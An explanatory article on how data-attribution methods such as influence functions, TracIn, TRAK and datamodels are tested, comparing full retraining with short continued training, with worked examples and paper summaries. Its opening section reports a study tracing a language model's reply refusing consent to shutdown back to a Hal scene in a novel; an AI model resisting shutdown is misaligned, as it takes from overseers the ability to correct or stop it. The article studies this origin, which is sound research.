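# Testing data-attribution methods by retraining and by short fine-tuning

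## What attribution scores predict and how they are checked

Training data attribution estimates how particular training examples affect the behaviour of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes a model, its training data and one behaviour of interest, and gives each training example a score. People use these scores to find mislabelled data, choose data for the next model, or trace a statement in a model's output to the documents behind it. The modern field dates from *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), which brought influence functions, a tool from the robust statistics of the 1970s, into machine learning. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a surge of new methods since then.

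In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) examined a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. They searched part of the training text of a language model with 52 billion parameters for the passages that most raised the probability of that reply. The top result was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer named Hal does not want its crew to leave. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing".

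The most direct way to check such a finding is to retrain the model without the Hal scene, but retraining a model that large is too expensive. Researchers therefore check attribution methods on smaller models, and they disagree about how. Some change the data and retrain from scratch, while others train the finished model a little further with the weight of one example changed. The two checks can favour different scores, and a problem with two parameters is enough to show one reason why.

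### Queries, scores and effects

A model's loss on an example measures how badly the model does on it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to minimize the average loss over the training set. A query is a test input together with a measured output that somebody wants explained, often the model's loss on that input. An attribution score is the number that a method gives to one training example for one query. Most scores are meant to predict the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in the query's output when one removes the example and retrains the model.

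Suppose a model has a single parameter and predicts the same waiting time for everyone. Its three training examples are 2, 4 and 9 minutes, and its loss is half the squared error, so training sets the prediction to their mean, 5 minutes. The query's output is the prediction itself. Retraining without the 9-minute example gives 3 minutes, so the leave-one-out effect of that example is −2. The effect is +0.5 for the 4-minute example and +1.5 for the 2-minute example.

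Scores are unnecessary here because retraining takes almost no time. With a million examples, measuring each one's effect this way would take a million retrainings. Gradient-based methods avoid this by computing all the scores from the finished model, or from a few saved copies of it.

### Two formulas

The gradient of a loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent, the standard way of training, takes many small steps against the gradient, and the learning rate sets the length of each step. Write f for the query's output, L(z) for the loss on training example z, and ∇ for a gradient at the finished parameters. The simplest score multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the products:

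Gradient dot product: ∇f · ∇L(z)

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains the reasoning behind it. A training step on z moves the parameters by minus the learning rate times ∇L(z), so it changes the query's loss by about minus the learning rate times the dot product of ∇L(z) and the gradient of the query's loss. If the product is positive, training on z lowers the query's loss, and reducing z's weight raises it. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea in TracIn, a method that adds up these products over checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

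The influence function starts from a different thought experiment. Take a small weight ε off example z and let training run to its new minimum. At the old minimum the slope of the training loss was zero. At the new one it must balance the missing pull of z, so it has to equal ε∇L(z). Near the old minimum the slope grows in proportion to the distance moved, and the factor of proportion is H, the curvature matrix (the Hessian), which holds the second derivatives of the training loss. Hence H times the shift equals ε∇L(z), and the shift is εH⁻¹∇L(z). A dot product with the query gradient turns the shift into a change in the query's output. In practice most people add a constant λ, the damping, to the curvature in every direction (I is the identity matrix):

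Damped influence function: ∇fᵀ (H + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Dividing the score by N gives the predicted effect of removing one example out of N. Both formulas describe removal, so when the query's output is a loss, a positive score means the example is helpful. Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign because it describes adding weight to an example.

In the waiting-time model, the curvature is 1 and the undamped formula predicts effects of −1.33, +0.33 and +1.00. The true effects are −2, +0.5 and +1.5. Each prediction is a third too small because the formula includes the slope of the removed example's loss but not the loss of its curvature. With a thousand examples, the same error would be 0.1%.

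The two scores differ in whether they account for curvature. In a direction where the training loss curves steeply, a small move greatly raises the loss on the other examples, so removing z barely shifts the minimum. In a flat direction, removing z can shift it far. Koh and Liang describe the inverse matrix as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal of z. The gradient dot product leaves this resistance out.

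A neural network's loss can have directions with zero or negative curvature, where the inverse either does not exist or makes no sense as a response to training. Damping with a large enough λ makes all the curvatures positive. It also penalizes the squared distance from the finished parameters, which keeps the predicted change small. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that this second effect justifies damping in its own right, because the whole calculation rests on an approximation that holds only near the finished model. Deng and colleagues note that λ is hard to tune without a clear ground truth, and that too small a value can badly hurt accuracy.

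The curvature matrix has as many rows as the model has parameters, so for a large network it is too big to store or invert. EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used, treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of the matrix from two much smaller matrices. TRAK (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) compresses the gradients by random projection, treats the network as a linear model in those gradients, and combines the results from several trained models.

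### How researchers measure agreement

The oldest protocol is to remove an example or a group, retrain from scratch (or from the original pretrained checkpoint), and compare the change in the query's output with the scores. The linear datamodeling score, now the most common form of this protocol, does this for many random subsets of the training data. A second protocol starts from the finished parameters and trains for a few steps on a perturbed loss, which is the usual training loss with more or less weight on one example. Researchers can measure the effect after every step and plot its agreement with the scores against the number of steps, which gives an agreement curve. They can also continue training for longer, in paired runs with and without the example, which suits people who have a finished model but can't repeat its training. Another target for comparison is the proximal Bregman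 response function, which replaces ordinary training with an objective that stays close to what influence functions compute.

Each protocol produces a list of measured effects to compare with the list of scores. Koh and Liang report the Pearson correlation, which is highest when plotting one list against the other gives points on a rising straight line. Park and colleagues use the Spearman correlation in the linear datamodeling score. It is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so only the order of the values matters. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors.

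For the three waiting times, all of these measures equal 1 even though every prediction is a third too small, because none of them detects an error in overall scale. They respond differently to a constant offset. If something unrelated to the removed example, such as extra training, had raised each measured effect by 3 minutes, both correlations would still be 1, but the cosine similarity would drop to 0.44. Wei and colleagues chose cosine similarity partly because it is stricter in this respect. Spearman is the least sensitive to size, since a method that scores one example slightly above another can get a perfect result even when the real effects differ fiftyfold.

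### When the protocols agree

A strictly convex loss has at most one minimum. The standard example is logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters. If training reaches the minimum, the final parameters don't depend on the starting point or on random choices such as the order of the data. As Wei and colleagues point out, retraining from scratch without an example then gives the same parameters as continuing to train the finished model without it. Both protocols therefore measure the same quantity, which the undamped influence function approximates when the change in the example's weight is small.

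Koh and Liang tested attribution scores with logistic regression on images of handwritten digits. For a test image that the model got wrong, they took the 500 training images with the largest scores and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss on the test image matched closely.

Koh and Liang also tested a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, which had not converged after 500,000 steps and needed a damping of 0.01. The Pearson correlation over the 100 most influential images was 0.86, which is a good result, but the experiment was different. They started each run from the finished parameters and trained for 30,000 steps, so what they called retraining was continued training. This distinction matters for a network, though it would not have mattered for logistic regression.

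A model with two parameters, a and b, shows why. Example P has zero loss when a + b = 1, and example Q has zero loss when a − b = 1. Training on both gives a = 1, b = 0. If Q is then removed, continued training leaves a unchanged because the model already fits P perfectly. Retraining from a = b = 0 ends at a = b = 0.5, the nearest point that fits P, so a changes by −0.5. The results differ because, without Q, every point on the line a + b = 1 is a minimum, and the starting point determines which one training reaches. The influence function gives Q a score of zero because the gradient of Q's loss is zero at the trained model, so it agrees with continued training.

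Neural networks often have more parameters than training examples, and their training loss then has many minima. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that influence functions matched leave-one-out retraining well for logistic regression but poorly for multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network. They attribute the mismatch partly to these many minima. Another cause is that people usually stop training a network before it reaches any minimum, to save money or avoid overfitting. If training then resumes, the model's output on the query changes even when no example is removed, so much of an apparent leave-one-out effect may come from the longer training. Damping adds to the mismatch because it penalizes distance from the finished model, and ordinary retraining has no such penalty.

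Even for a convex loss, the guarantee covers only runs that reach the minimum. A short run stops well before that.

### One steep direction and one flat one

Suppose a trained model sits exactly at the minimum of a loss with two parameters. The curvature is 1 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second. The learning rate is 0.1, each step uses the full training loss, and the removed example's loss is assumed to be linear, so its slope stays the same as the parameters move.

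Take a little weight off an example and resume training. In a direction where the example's loss has slope 1, the first step moves the parameter by 0.1 per unit of removed weight. From then on the rest of the training loss has a slope too, equal to the curvature h times the distance already covered, and it pulls back. Each later step therefore keeps a fraction 1 − 0.1h of the distance and adds another 0.1. After k steps these contributions sum to

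shift per unit of gradient = (1 − (1 − 0.1h)ᵏ) / h

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) derives the same expression for a stretch of training in which gradients and curvature stay roughly constant.

Let the query gradient be (1, 1). Example A has gradient (1, 0), entirely in the steep direction, and example B has gradient (0, 0.5), entirely in the flat one. An example's effect on the query is its gradient multiplied by the shift in its direction. The last three columns are used in the comparison with damping below.

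| Steps | Effect of A | Effect of B | Matching damping | Damped score of A | Damped score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 4.76 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 4.55 |
| Limit | 1 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 50 |

After one step, A matters twice as much as B, but B overtakes A at step 17 and matters fifty times as much in the limit. The data, model and query are the same throughout the table, so the number of steps alone reverses the ranking. By step 17, training is nearly finished along the steep direction and has hardly begun along the flat one. A reaches 95 percent of its final effect in 29 steps, while B needs about 3,000.

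For a quadratic loss, the gap between a run with the example and a run without it grows by the same formula from any shared starting point, whether that is the finished model or a random one. Ten steps of continued training therefore differ from a retraining run of many thousands of steps only in the number of steps. In a real network the starting point also matters, as the case of P and Q showed.

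### Step count as damping

The damped influence function divides a gradient by h + λ instead of h. Bae and colleagues show that a run of k steps has much the same effect if one sets

λ = 1 / (learning rate × k)

which here is 1/(0.1k), or 10/k. The two expressions agree at both extremes. In a direction that is steep compared with λ, training has time to finish, and both give about 1/h. In a direction that is flat compared with λ, the pull from the other examples has not yet built up, so the parameter has drifted at a constant 0.1 per step. Both then give about 0.1k, and curvature drops out.

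With k = 1, the shift is 0.1 in every direction regardless of curvature, so the effect of one step is exactly 0.1 times the gradient dot product. As k grows, the damping that matches k steps falls towards zero, and the limit is the undamped influence function. The gradient dot product and the undamped influence function are therefore two ends of one scale, and the damping sets the position between them.

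The match in between is only rough, and no choice of penalty makes it exact for every curvature at once. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares gradient descent stopped at time t with a quadratic penalty of strength 1/t, which is the same pairing. It proves an inequality which implies that, for very small steps, the shift of the stopped run is between 1 and 1.30 times the damped shift. The 0.65 against 0.50 in the table is close to the upper end of that range.

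An error of that size can still change a ranking. In this example, the damped score puts B ahead once λ falls below 0.98, which corresponds to a run of about 10 steps, but B actually moves ahead at step 17. The correspondence between λ and the number of steps also assumes plain gradient descent on a loss that is close to quadratic, so it doesn't apply to a network trained long enough for the curvature of its loss to change.

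Even so, choosing the damping λ also roughly determines how long a training run the scores will predict, even if λ was chosen only to make a matrix invertible. At a learning rate of 0.1, a damping of 0.01 corresponds to a run of about 1,000 steps, and 0.001 to about 10,000. Wei and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this when they compared influence functions with limited continued training of small networks. The similarity rose as they increased the damping, and they settled on 0.01 instead of the 0.001 that earlier work had used.

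Choosing a test also implicitly chooses a training length. The gradient dot product has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the effects of A and B after 10 steps, while the undamped influence function has 0.62. After 100 steps, the dot product has a similarity of 0.62 and the influence function has 0.98.

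## The case for retraining without the data

Defenders of retraining say a test should train for as long as the original model was trained. Most people who look up attribution scores want to know what the model would have done without some of its data. Koh and Liang ask this about a single training example. Park and colleagues extend the question to any subset of the training set, and consider an attribution method useful to the extent that it predicts the result of training on that subset alone. The direct way to get that result is to retrain without the other data.

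The question also matters in practice, because a developer considering whether to drop a website from the next model's training text will train that model from scratch and needs to know how it will behave. Continued training can give the wrong answer because the finished model has already learned from that data. In the example with P and Q, continued training shows only that the model keeps what it learned from Q, while retraining shows what the model would have learned without Q.

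### When the obvious documents are not the cause

Reading the top-ranked examples and judging whether they look relevant takes much less compute than retraining. Park and colleagues object that such judgments are subjective, and they ran an experiment in which the relevance of training examples did not match their effect on the model. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, on abstracts from FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark that labels each training abstract with the facts it states. They then looked at facts that the model got right only after this fine-tuning. If relevance matched effect, a good attribution method would rank the abstracts that state the fact at the top.

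By that standard, TRAK did worse than BM25, a search formula that mostly counts shared words. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when a labelled abstract always comes first, was 0.42 for TRAK and 0.77 for BM25. Park and colleagues then removed abstracts and repeated the fine-tuning from the original pretrained checkpoint. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell by 34% without the abstracts that TRAK ranked highest, by 10% without those BM25 ranked highest, and by only 12% without the abstracts that state the facts.

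So the model could still produce most of the facts after every abstract labelled as stating them was removed. Park and colleagues suggest that it may combine several statements, or learn from the form of a sentence. For example, an abstract that calls a person from Bulgaria "Bulgarian" may help the model call a person from Korea "Korean". Labelling errors may also contribute, but they are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The experiment covers 50 queries and one small model, but it shows that a document can support a statement without having caused the model to make it.

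A test on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, gave a similar result. For each of 100 target pairs, Park and colleagues removed 400 training pairs, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained the model from scratch. Removing the pairs TRAK chose lowered the similarity between the target image and its caption by 0.36. Removing the pairs that looked most similar to the target lowered it by 0.11, and removing the pairs TracIn chose had no significant effect.

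### Leave-one-out retraining

The simplest form of the protocol measures leave-one-out effects directly by retraining the model without one example, putting that example back, removing the next, and repeating until there are enough effects to correlate with the scores. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021) keep the settings and the random initialization the same when they retrain without an example.

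Each retrained model can serve any number of queries, so the total computing time depends on how many examples one removes. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, a fast implementation can train a small network on half the images in 17 seconds on one A100 graphics processor. Even at that speed, retraining once without each image in turn would take about 20 days. Researchers therefore usually retrain only for the examples that a method ranks highest, which leaves the other scores untested.

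Even if retraining were fast, removing one example among many thousands may have almost no effect, often because the model can learn the same thing from another example. Karthikeyan and Søgaard draw a classifier whose boundary depends on a pair of neighbouring points. Deleting either point hardly moves the boundary, but deleting both changes it completely, so neither point would appear to matter in a leave-one-out test.

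### What the early experiments compared

"Retraining" meant different things in different papers, which makes the early results for neural networks easy to misread. Koh and Liang compared scores with true refits only for models with a convex loss. These were logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a kink where the second derivative doesn't exist. For the support vector machine, they computed the scores on a smoothed version of the loss and got a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes. For their small neural network, they only continued training, and they used a tenth of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, to keep even that computation manageable.

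Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, did much to damage the reputation of influence functions for large networks. They followed Koh and Liang's procedure, so their ground truth also came from continued training. For networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they removed one of the 40 highest-scoring examples and continued training for 6% of the original steps. For the MNIST test image with the highest loss, the Pearson correlation was 0.95 for the small network from Koh and Liang's experiment and 0.24 for the 50-layer ResNet-50. On ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs, they continued training for about 5% of the original time, and the correlations for two test images were below 0.15.

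Agreement also depended on weight decay and on which examples were compared. For a tiny network that classified iris flowers, the Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 without it. For the small MNIST network, agreement was good for the highest-scoring examples but much worse for examples at the 30th percentile of the scores. A high correlation over the top 100 examples may therefore be weak evidence about the rest of the ranking.

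Basu and colleagues doubted their own ground truth on ImageNet. When they trained the model for the same extra time with nothing removed, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph. They also compared continued training with retraining from scratch. The final parameters were close, and the scores agreed about equally well with the results of both. This is some reason to think the scores would also have failed against full retraining, but the fragility results themselves came from continued training. The reason for the fragility remained unclear, and in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the metrics and procedures used to validate the scores.

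Karthikeyan and Søgaard retrained networks from scratch. They used about 1,000 training images of the digits 0 and 1, and about 800 of the letters A and B, so leave-one-out retraining took little compute. They measured the leave-one-out effects twice, changing only the random initialization of the network. The two sets of effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.043 for the digits and 0.008 for the letters. When they changed only the order of the training data, the correlations were 0.112 and 0.004. These correlations compare leave-one-out effects with each other, though people sometimes remember the result as weak agreement between attribution scores and leave-one-out effects.

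Karthikeyan and Søgaard averaged the leave-one-out effects over 20 networks and compared the result with the average over 20 others. The correlation for the digits was 0.60, up from 0.24 for pairs of single networks, but for the letters it stayed near zero. They concluded that leave-one-out effects are not a gold standard for networks, and proposed testing whether a method can find poisoned examples, which are training images with a planted mark and a false label.

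By these numbers, removing one image from a small set changes a network less than a new random seed does. A defender of retraining can accept this and still reject the conclusion, because removing more data may solve the problem. Basu and colleagues themselves suggested measuring the influence of groups in large models.

### From one example to random halves

Suppose that each of 50,000 training examples shifts a query's output by one unit, about half of them up and half down, and that the effects add up. Removing one example then changes the output by one unit. If one instead trains many models on random halves of the data, their outputs vary with a standard deviation of √50,000 / 2, or about 112 units, because each half contains a different mix of upward and downward examples. The variation between random seeds doesn't grow in the same way, so the effect of the data is much easier to see.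 Each run also carries information about all 50,000 examples, because each is either in or out.

Retraining on random halves of the data also detects examples that can replace each other. Suppose the model gets a query right if its training set contains at least one of two near-identical images, and wrong otherwise. Removing either image from the full set changes nothing, so both leave-one-out effects are zero. A random half omits the second image about half the time, and the model then gets the query right only if the first is present. The same holds with the images swapped, so adding either one has an average effect of about one half.

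In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) used random subsets to compute scores as well as to test them. They trained a network on each subset and recorded which examples it contained and the network's output on the query. They then fit a linear regression, called a datamodel, to predict the output from which examples were present, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Each example's weight in the regression is its attribution score.

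The method needs a huge number of models. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, and about four million in total across two datasets and several subset sizes. On new subsets of the same kind, the method's predictions had a Pearson correlation above 0.99 with the expected outputs. Ilyas and colleagues also used the scores to choose training images to remove. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images (0.4% of the data) was enough to make retrained networks misclassify the test image.

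Ilyas and colleagues stress that a datamodel describes all the models a training procedure can produce, not one particular model. They consider this an advantage because two networks trained on the same data can behave quite differently. It also means that the scores cannot explain why two networks trained on the same data with different seeds differ.

### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues turned the same idea into a test for any attribution method. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, takes five steps:

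1. Draw M random subsets of the training set, each with the same share α of the examples.
2. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. This sum is the prediction for the query.
3. Train R models from scratch on each subset, each with its own random seed, and average their outputs on the query.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the M predictions and the M averages.
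5. Do the same for other queries, using the same retrained models, and average the correlations.

Written out for one query:

LDS = Spearman correlation, over m = 1 … M, of Σ τᵢ (sum over examples i in Sₘ) and (1/R) Σ f(Sₘ, r) (sum over seeds r = 1 … R)

Here τᵢ is the score of example i, Sₘ is the m-th subset, and f(Sₘ, r) is the output of the model trained on that subset with seed r. The sum in step 2 is for scores that describe what an example adds to the output. For scores that describe the effect of removing an example, one sums the scores of the examples left out, which gives the same ranking of subsets. Park and colleagues used five seeds, 2,000 queries and 100 subsets, each with half of the data. For classifiers, they used the logarithm of p/(1 − p) as the output, where p is the probability of the correct class, because sums of scores predict this quantity better than they predict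 the loss.

The average over seeds estimates the expected output over all random choices in training. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) defines the LDS using that expectation and describes the score as standard practice in the field.

The LDS is a rank correlation, so it cannot measure the size of an effect. In the waiting-time model, the influence function predicts only a third of the true change for each subset with a single example, but the LDS over those subsets is still 1.

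The LDS also can't show that a particular example mattered. In the earlier case of 50,000 examples with effects of one unit, a method could give one example the wrong sign and score the rest correctly, and its predictions for random subsets would still have a Pearson correlation of 0.99996 with the correct ones. If it were feasible to compute the LDS for the 52-billion-parameter model, a high value would make the whole set of scores more credible, but it wouldn't show that the scene with Hal affected the reply about being shut down. Showing that would require removing the scene, perhaps along with similar passages, and retraining.

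Adding up individual scores also loses information about how training examples act together. In the earlier example, the model needed only one of two images to answer a query. Suppose instead that it needs both. Adding the first image now matters only if the second is present, which is again about half the time, so both images again get a score of one half. Individual scores therefore can't distinguish the two cases. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that different patterns of joint effects can lead to the same individual scores. Models that predict the result for a whole subset directly can preserve these effects better than a sum can.

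### Datamodels and TRAK on the same test

Park and colleagues compared TRAK with several earlier methods. The first two rows of the table are for ResNet-9, a small image network, trained on the cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 and on all of CIFAR-10. The third is for the language model BERT, fine-tuned on QNLI, the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question. The last is for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Each cell gives the LDS, with the number of trained models used to compute the attribution scores in brackets. That number doesn't include the retrained models that serve as ground truth.

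| Data | TRAK | TracIn | Influence function | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 0.203 (5) | 0.056 (100) | not reported | 0.162 (1,000) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20) | 0.056 (20) | 0.037 (1) | 0.199 (5,000) |
| QNLI | 0.416 (10) | 0.077 (1) | 0.114 (1) | 0.344 (20,000) |
| ImageNet | 0.188 (100) | 0.008 (1) | 0.037 (20) | 0.145 (30,000) |

Datamodels outperform TRAK when they can use enough models. Park and colleagues call them an "oracle" of sorts for the LDS, since the regression fits the quantity that the LDS tests. TRAK gets similar results with, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation. This made retraining useful even to people who could never do it with their own models, because they could choose a method that needed little computation and had passed a retraining test on small models.

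Park and colleagues computed influence functions only for the last layer of each network, because with more layers the calculation diverged or ran out of memory. The low figure of 0.037 therefore comes from one rough approximation, and better approximations of the curvature could score much higher. Park and colleagues also designed TRAK with the LDS in mind. For CIFAR-10, they chose how many scores to set to zero by maximizing the LDS on the models that produced the scores, though not on the models used for the test. The experiments on facts and captions are useful here because they measured the effect of removing a chosen group and didn't involve the LDS.

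Even the best value in the table is far below 1. Part of the gap is due to the methods, but even a perfect method would fall short, because an average over five seeds still contains random variation and because adding up the effects of individual examples misses their joint effects. LDS is therefore mainly useful for comparing methods on the same retrained models, and a score of 0.27 doesn't mean that TRAK captures 27% of the data's effect.

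Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds of retraining test on nine methods in *dattri*, a software library for data attribution. For logistic regression, influence functions did well on both. For neural networks, all nine methods were close to random on the leave-one-out test, but six beat random on the LDS, TRAK by a wide margin. This is what one would expect if leave-one-out effects in networks are mostly noise, which no method can predict. Researchers who ran only the leave-one-out test might therefore have rejected all nine methods for neural networks.

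### What the test costs

The cost of an LDS evaluation is a simple product:

cost = number of subsets × seeds per subset × cost of one full training run

The number of queries hardly affects the compute needed, because each retrained model can be used for all of them. With 100 subsets and five seeds, Park and colleagues needed 500 training runs for each dataset. At 17 seconds per run, the CIFAR-10 runs take less than two and a half hours on one processor. Vary and colleagues wanted more precise reference values and trained 300 × 40 = 12,000 networks on CIFAR-10. They used 400 × 20 = 8,000 models each for BERT and for the language model GPT-2 fine-tuned on a small set of Wikipedia articles.

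Researchers need to do this retraining only once per benchmark. Vary and colleagues published the outputs of their retrained models, and Deng and colleagues offer trained checkpoints with their library, so anyone with a new attribution method can test it on the same models with almost no extra computation. This doesn't help someone who wants to check the scores for a new, larger model, because no one has published retrained versions of that model or their outputs.

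For a large language model, the total cost is prohibitive. A run on half of the data costs about half as much as the original training, so 500 runs cost about as much as training the model 250 times. If one full training run costs $1 million, the test costs about $250 million. Vary and colleagues propose statistical corrections for random noise that can reduce the number of runs by a factor of two to five, but the test would still cost at least $50 million. They note that the LDS has become the standard measure, although its expense limits it to small scales.

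In *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution in large language models, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) give the amount of computation retraining takes as a main reason for testing in other ways. They call leave-one-out evaluation "prohibitively expensive" and consider it infeasible to use the LDS on language models much larger than the smaller ones others have tested it on. They also argue that retraining tests don't measure how useful the scores are in practice. Their benchmark therefore consists of tasks for which people might want attribution scores, such as filtering unsafe examples, finding the source of a fact and selecting training data.

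For the filtering task, Jiao and colleagues hide fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and check whether a method ranks the unsafe ones highest. The benchmark supplies the trained models, so the user only has to compute the scores. In some tasks, methods that don't estimate the effect of training, such as a language model that classifies texts as safe or unsafe, did as well as the attribution methods or better. This is a good reason to use the classifier if the goal is only clean data, but it also gives defenders of retraining a reason to distrust the task as a test of attribution, since a method can succeed without any information about how the model learned. Search by shared words can succeed in the same way in tests on facts, so Jiao and colleagues paraphrase part of their data to reduce this advantage.

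*Under the Influence* (2026) uses another check that takes little compute: it compares the ten highest-scoring training sentences for a query with annotations of what each sentence contains. For models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for factual queries mentioned only one of the things that the fact connects. Only 19% mentioned them together, although one would expect those sentences to matter most. The scores may be wrong, or the models may have learned the facts in this indirect way, as mT5-small seems to have done. Retraining without the sentences could show which explanation is right, but annotations alone can't.

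The data selection task in *DATE-LM* does include some training. Jiao and colleagues take a checkpoint from an early or late stage of pretraining, train it for 200 steps on about 100,000 examples selected by a method, and measure the result on seven standard language tasks. They cite earlier work in which such short runs predicted the results of full training well. The 200 steps test whether the selected data improve an existing model, but not what the model would have been like if it had been trained without them.

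## The case for a few training steps on a perturbed loss

Training for as long as the original run may be the wrong test even when there is enough compute to do it. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) argue that a small change to the training loss pushes the parameters further and further from the path they would otherwise have taken. After enough steps, a score computed at one checkpoint no longer predicts the difference. They conclude that attribution scores can predict the effect of only a limited number of steps, and that tests should measure the effect over that range.

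They wanted to explain the weak results that Basu and colleagues and Karthikeyan and Søgaard had reported for neural networks. They treated both sets of results as evidence about retraining, although Basu and colleagues got their ground truth from continued training. The cause could be an error in the formulas, which better formulas would fix, or something in training itself. To find out which, they examined five assumptions behind the scores and decided they could repair four.

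### Five assumptions

Adding ε times the loss on one example to the training loss changes that example's weight, and a negative ε reduces it. An influence function is meant to give the rate at which the final parameters change with ε.

This presupposes that each value of ε leads to one definite set of final parameters. The usual derivation ensures this by assuming a strictly convex loss, which neural networks don't have. Schioppa and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that a weaker condition is enough. If the training loss has zero gradient and an invertible curvature matrix at the trained model's parameters, then for small ε the perturbed loss has exactly one zero-gradient point nearby, and that point moves with ε at the rate the influence function gives.

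The next assumption is that the curvature matrix can be inverted safely. Most of its eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along its principal directions, are close to zero, and dividing by them magnifies every error. Damping removes the negative curvatures only if it is larger in magnitude than the most negative one. In Schioppa and colleagues' ResNet, that was about −5, while the regularization was about 0.0001. They therefore use a standard procedure called Arnoldi iteration to find the directions with the largest curvature, positive or negative, and hold the parameters fixed in all the others. This makes the calculation stable, but an example whose gradient lies entirely in a flat direction, like example B in the first section, gets a score of zero.

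Influence functions also ignore the path that training takes. A suitable minimum may exist near the finished model, but training on the perturbed loss isn't guaranteed to end there. TracIn follows the path through its checkpoints, but it relies on a fourth assumption, that one can add up the effects of separate steps as if they were independent. It therefore doesn't account for how an early change alters later steps. Schioppa and colleagues correct both problems by tracing the effect of ε through every step.

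The fifth assumption remains even if the rate of change is exactly right. To predict the effect of a real change in weight, all these methods multiply that rate by ε. This first-order expansion holds only while the parameters stay close to where they would have been without the change. If the gap keeps growing as training continues, the expansion eventually fails.

### How one step affects the next

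Let J be the shift in the parameters per unit of ε, η the learning rate, H the curvature matrix of the current batch's loss, and ∇L(x) the gradient of the reweighted example's loss. Theorem 2 is a sum over all the training steps, but it is easier to read one step at a time:

Jₜ₊₁ = Jₜ − η∇L(x) − ηHₜJₜ

The middle term is the direct effect of the reweighted example, and TracIn sums only these effects. The last term arises because the parameters have already shifted, and the gradient of the batch's loss is slightly different there, which changes the next step too.

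Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the example contributes a constant slope of 1 for ten steps. TracIn adds up these contributions and gets a shift of 1. If the curvature is 1, the true shift is only 0.65, like the effect of example A after ten steps in the first section. If the curvature is −5, each step enlarges the existing gap by half, and the true shift is 11.3. A real network is unlikely to keep the same curvature in one direction for ten steps, but the calculation shows that TracIn's sum can be too large or far too small. When Schioppa and colleagues continued training BERT with plain gradient descent, TracIn predicted the parameter changes less accurately than the full formula for every perturbation except the smallest, 0.0001.

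Hara, Nitanda and Maehara had already derived this effect in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (2019). Their method stores the batch, learning rate and parameters of every training step, then goes back through the steps and multiplies the query's gradient by I − ηH at each one. For a strongly convex loss, they prove an error bound that shrinks as further steps follow. For a non-convex loss, the bound grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, because they assume a smaller learning rate for longer runs. The sum of the learning rates then also grows with the square root of the number of steps, and Schioppa and colleagues' next theorem depends on this sum.

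### How far two runs can drift apart

Theorem 3 compares a run on the perturbed loss with a run on the ordinary loss. Both start from the same parameters and use the same batches. If S is the sum of the learning rates over all the steps so far, then

distance between the parameters ≤ C |ε| S (1 + exp(2AS))

Here C limits how much the perturbation can change the gradient per unit of ε, and A limits how fast the gradients can change as the parameters move. The proof shows that each step multiplies the existing gap between the perturbed and unperturbed parameters by at most 1 + ηA and adds at most ηC|ε| to it.

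The theorem gives only an upper limit, and real runs may stay far below it. For a convex loss, the gap levels off while the limit keeps growing, so we can't tell from the theorem alone whether prediction must fail over a full training run. Schioppa and colleagues call the bound pessimistic. They measured the gap in BERT, fine-tuned on SST-2 (a set of sentences labelled as positive or negative), and in a ResNet trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Starting from a checkpoint partway through training, they added ε times the loss on a fixed batch of 16 training examples at every step and compared the parameters with those of an unperturbed run.

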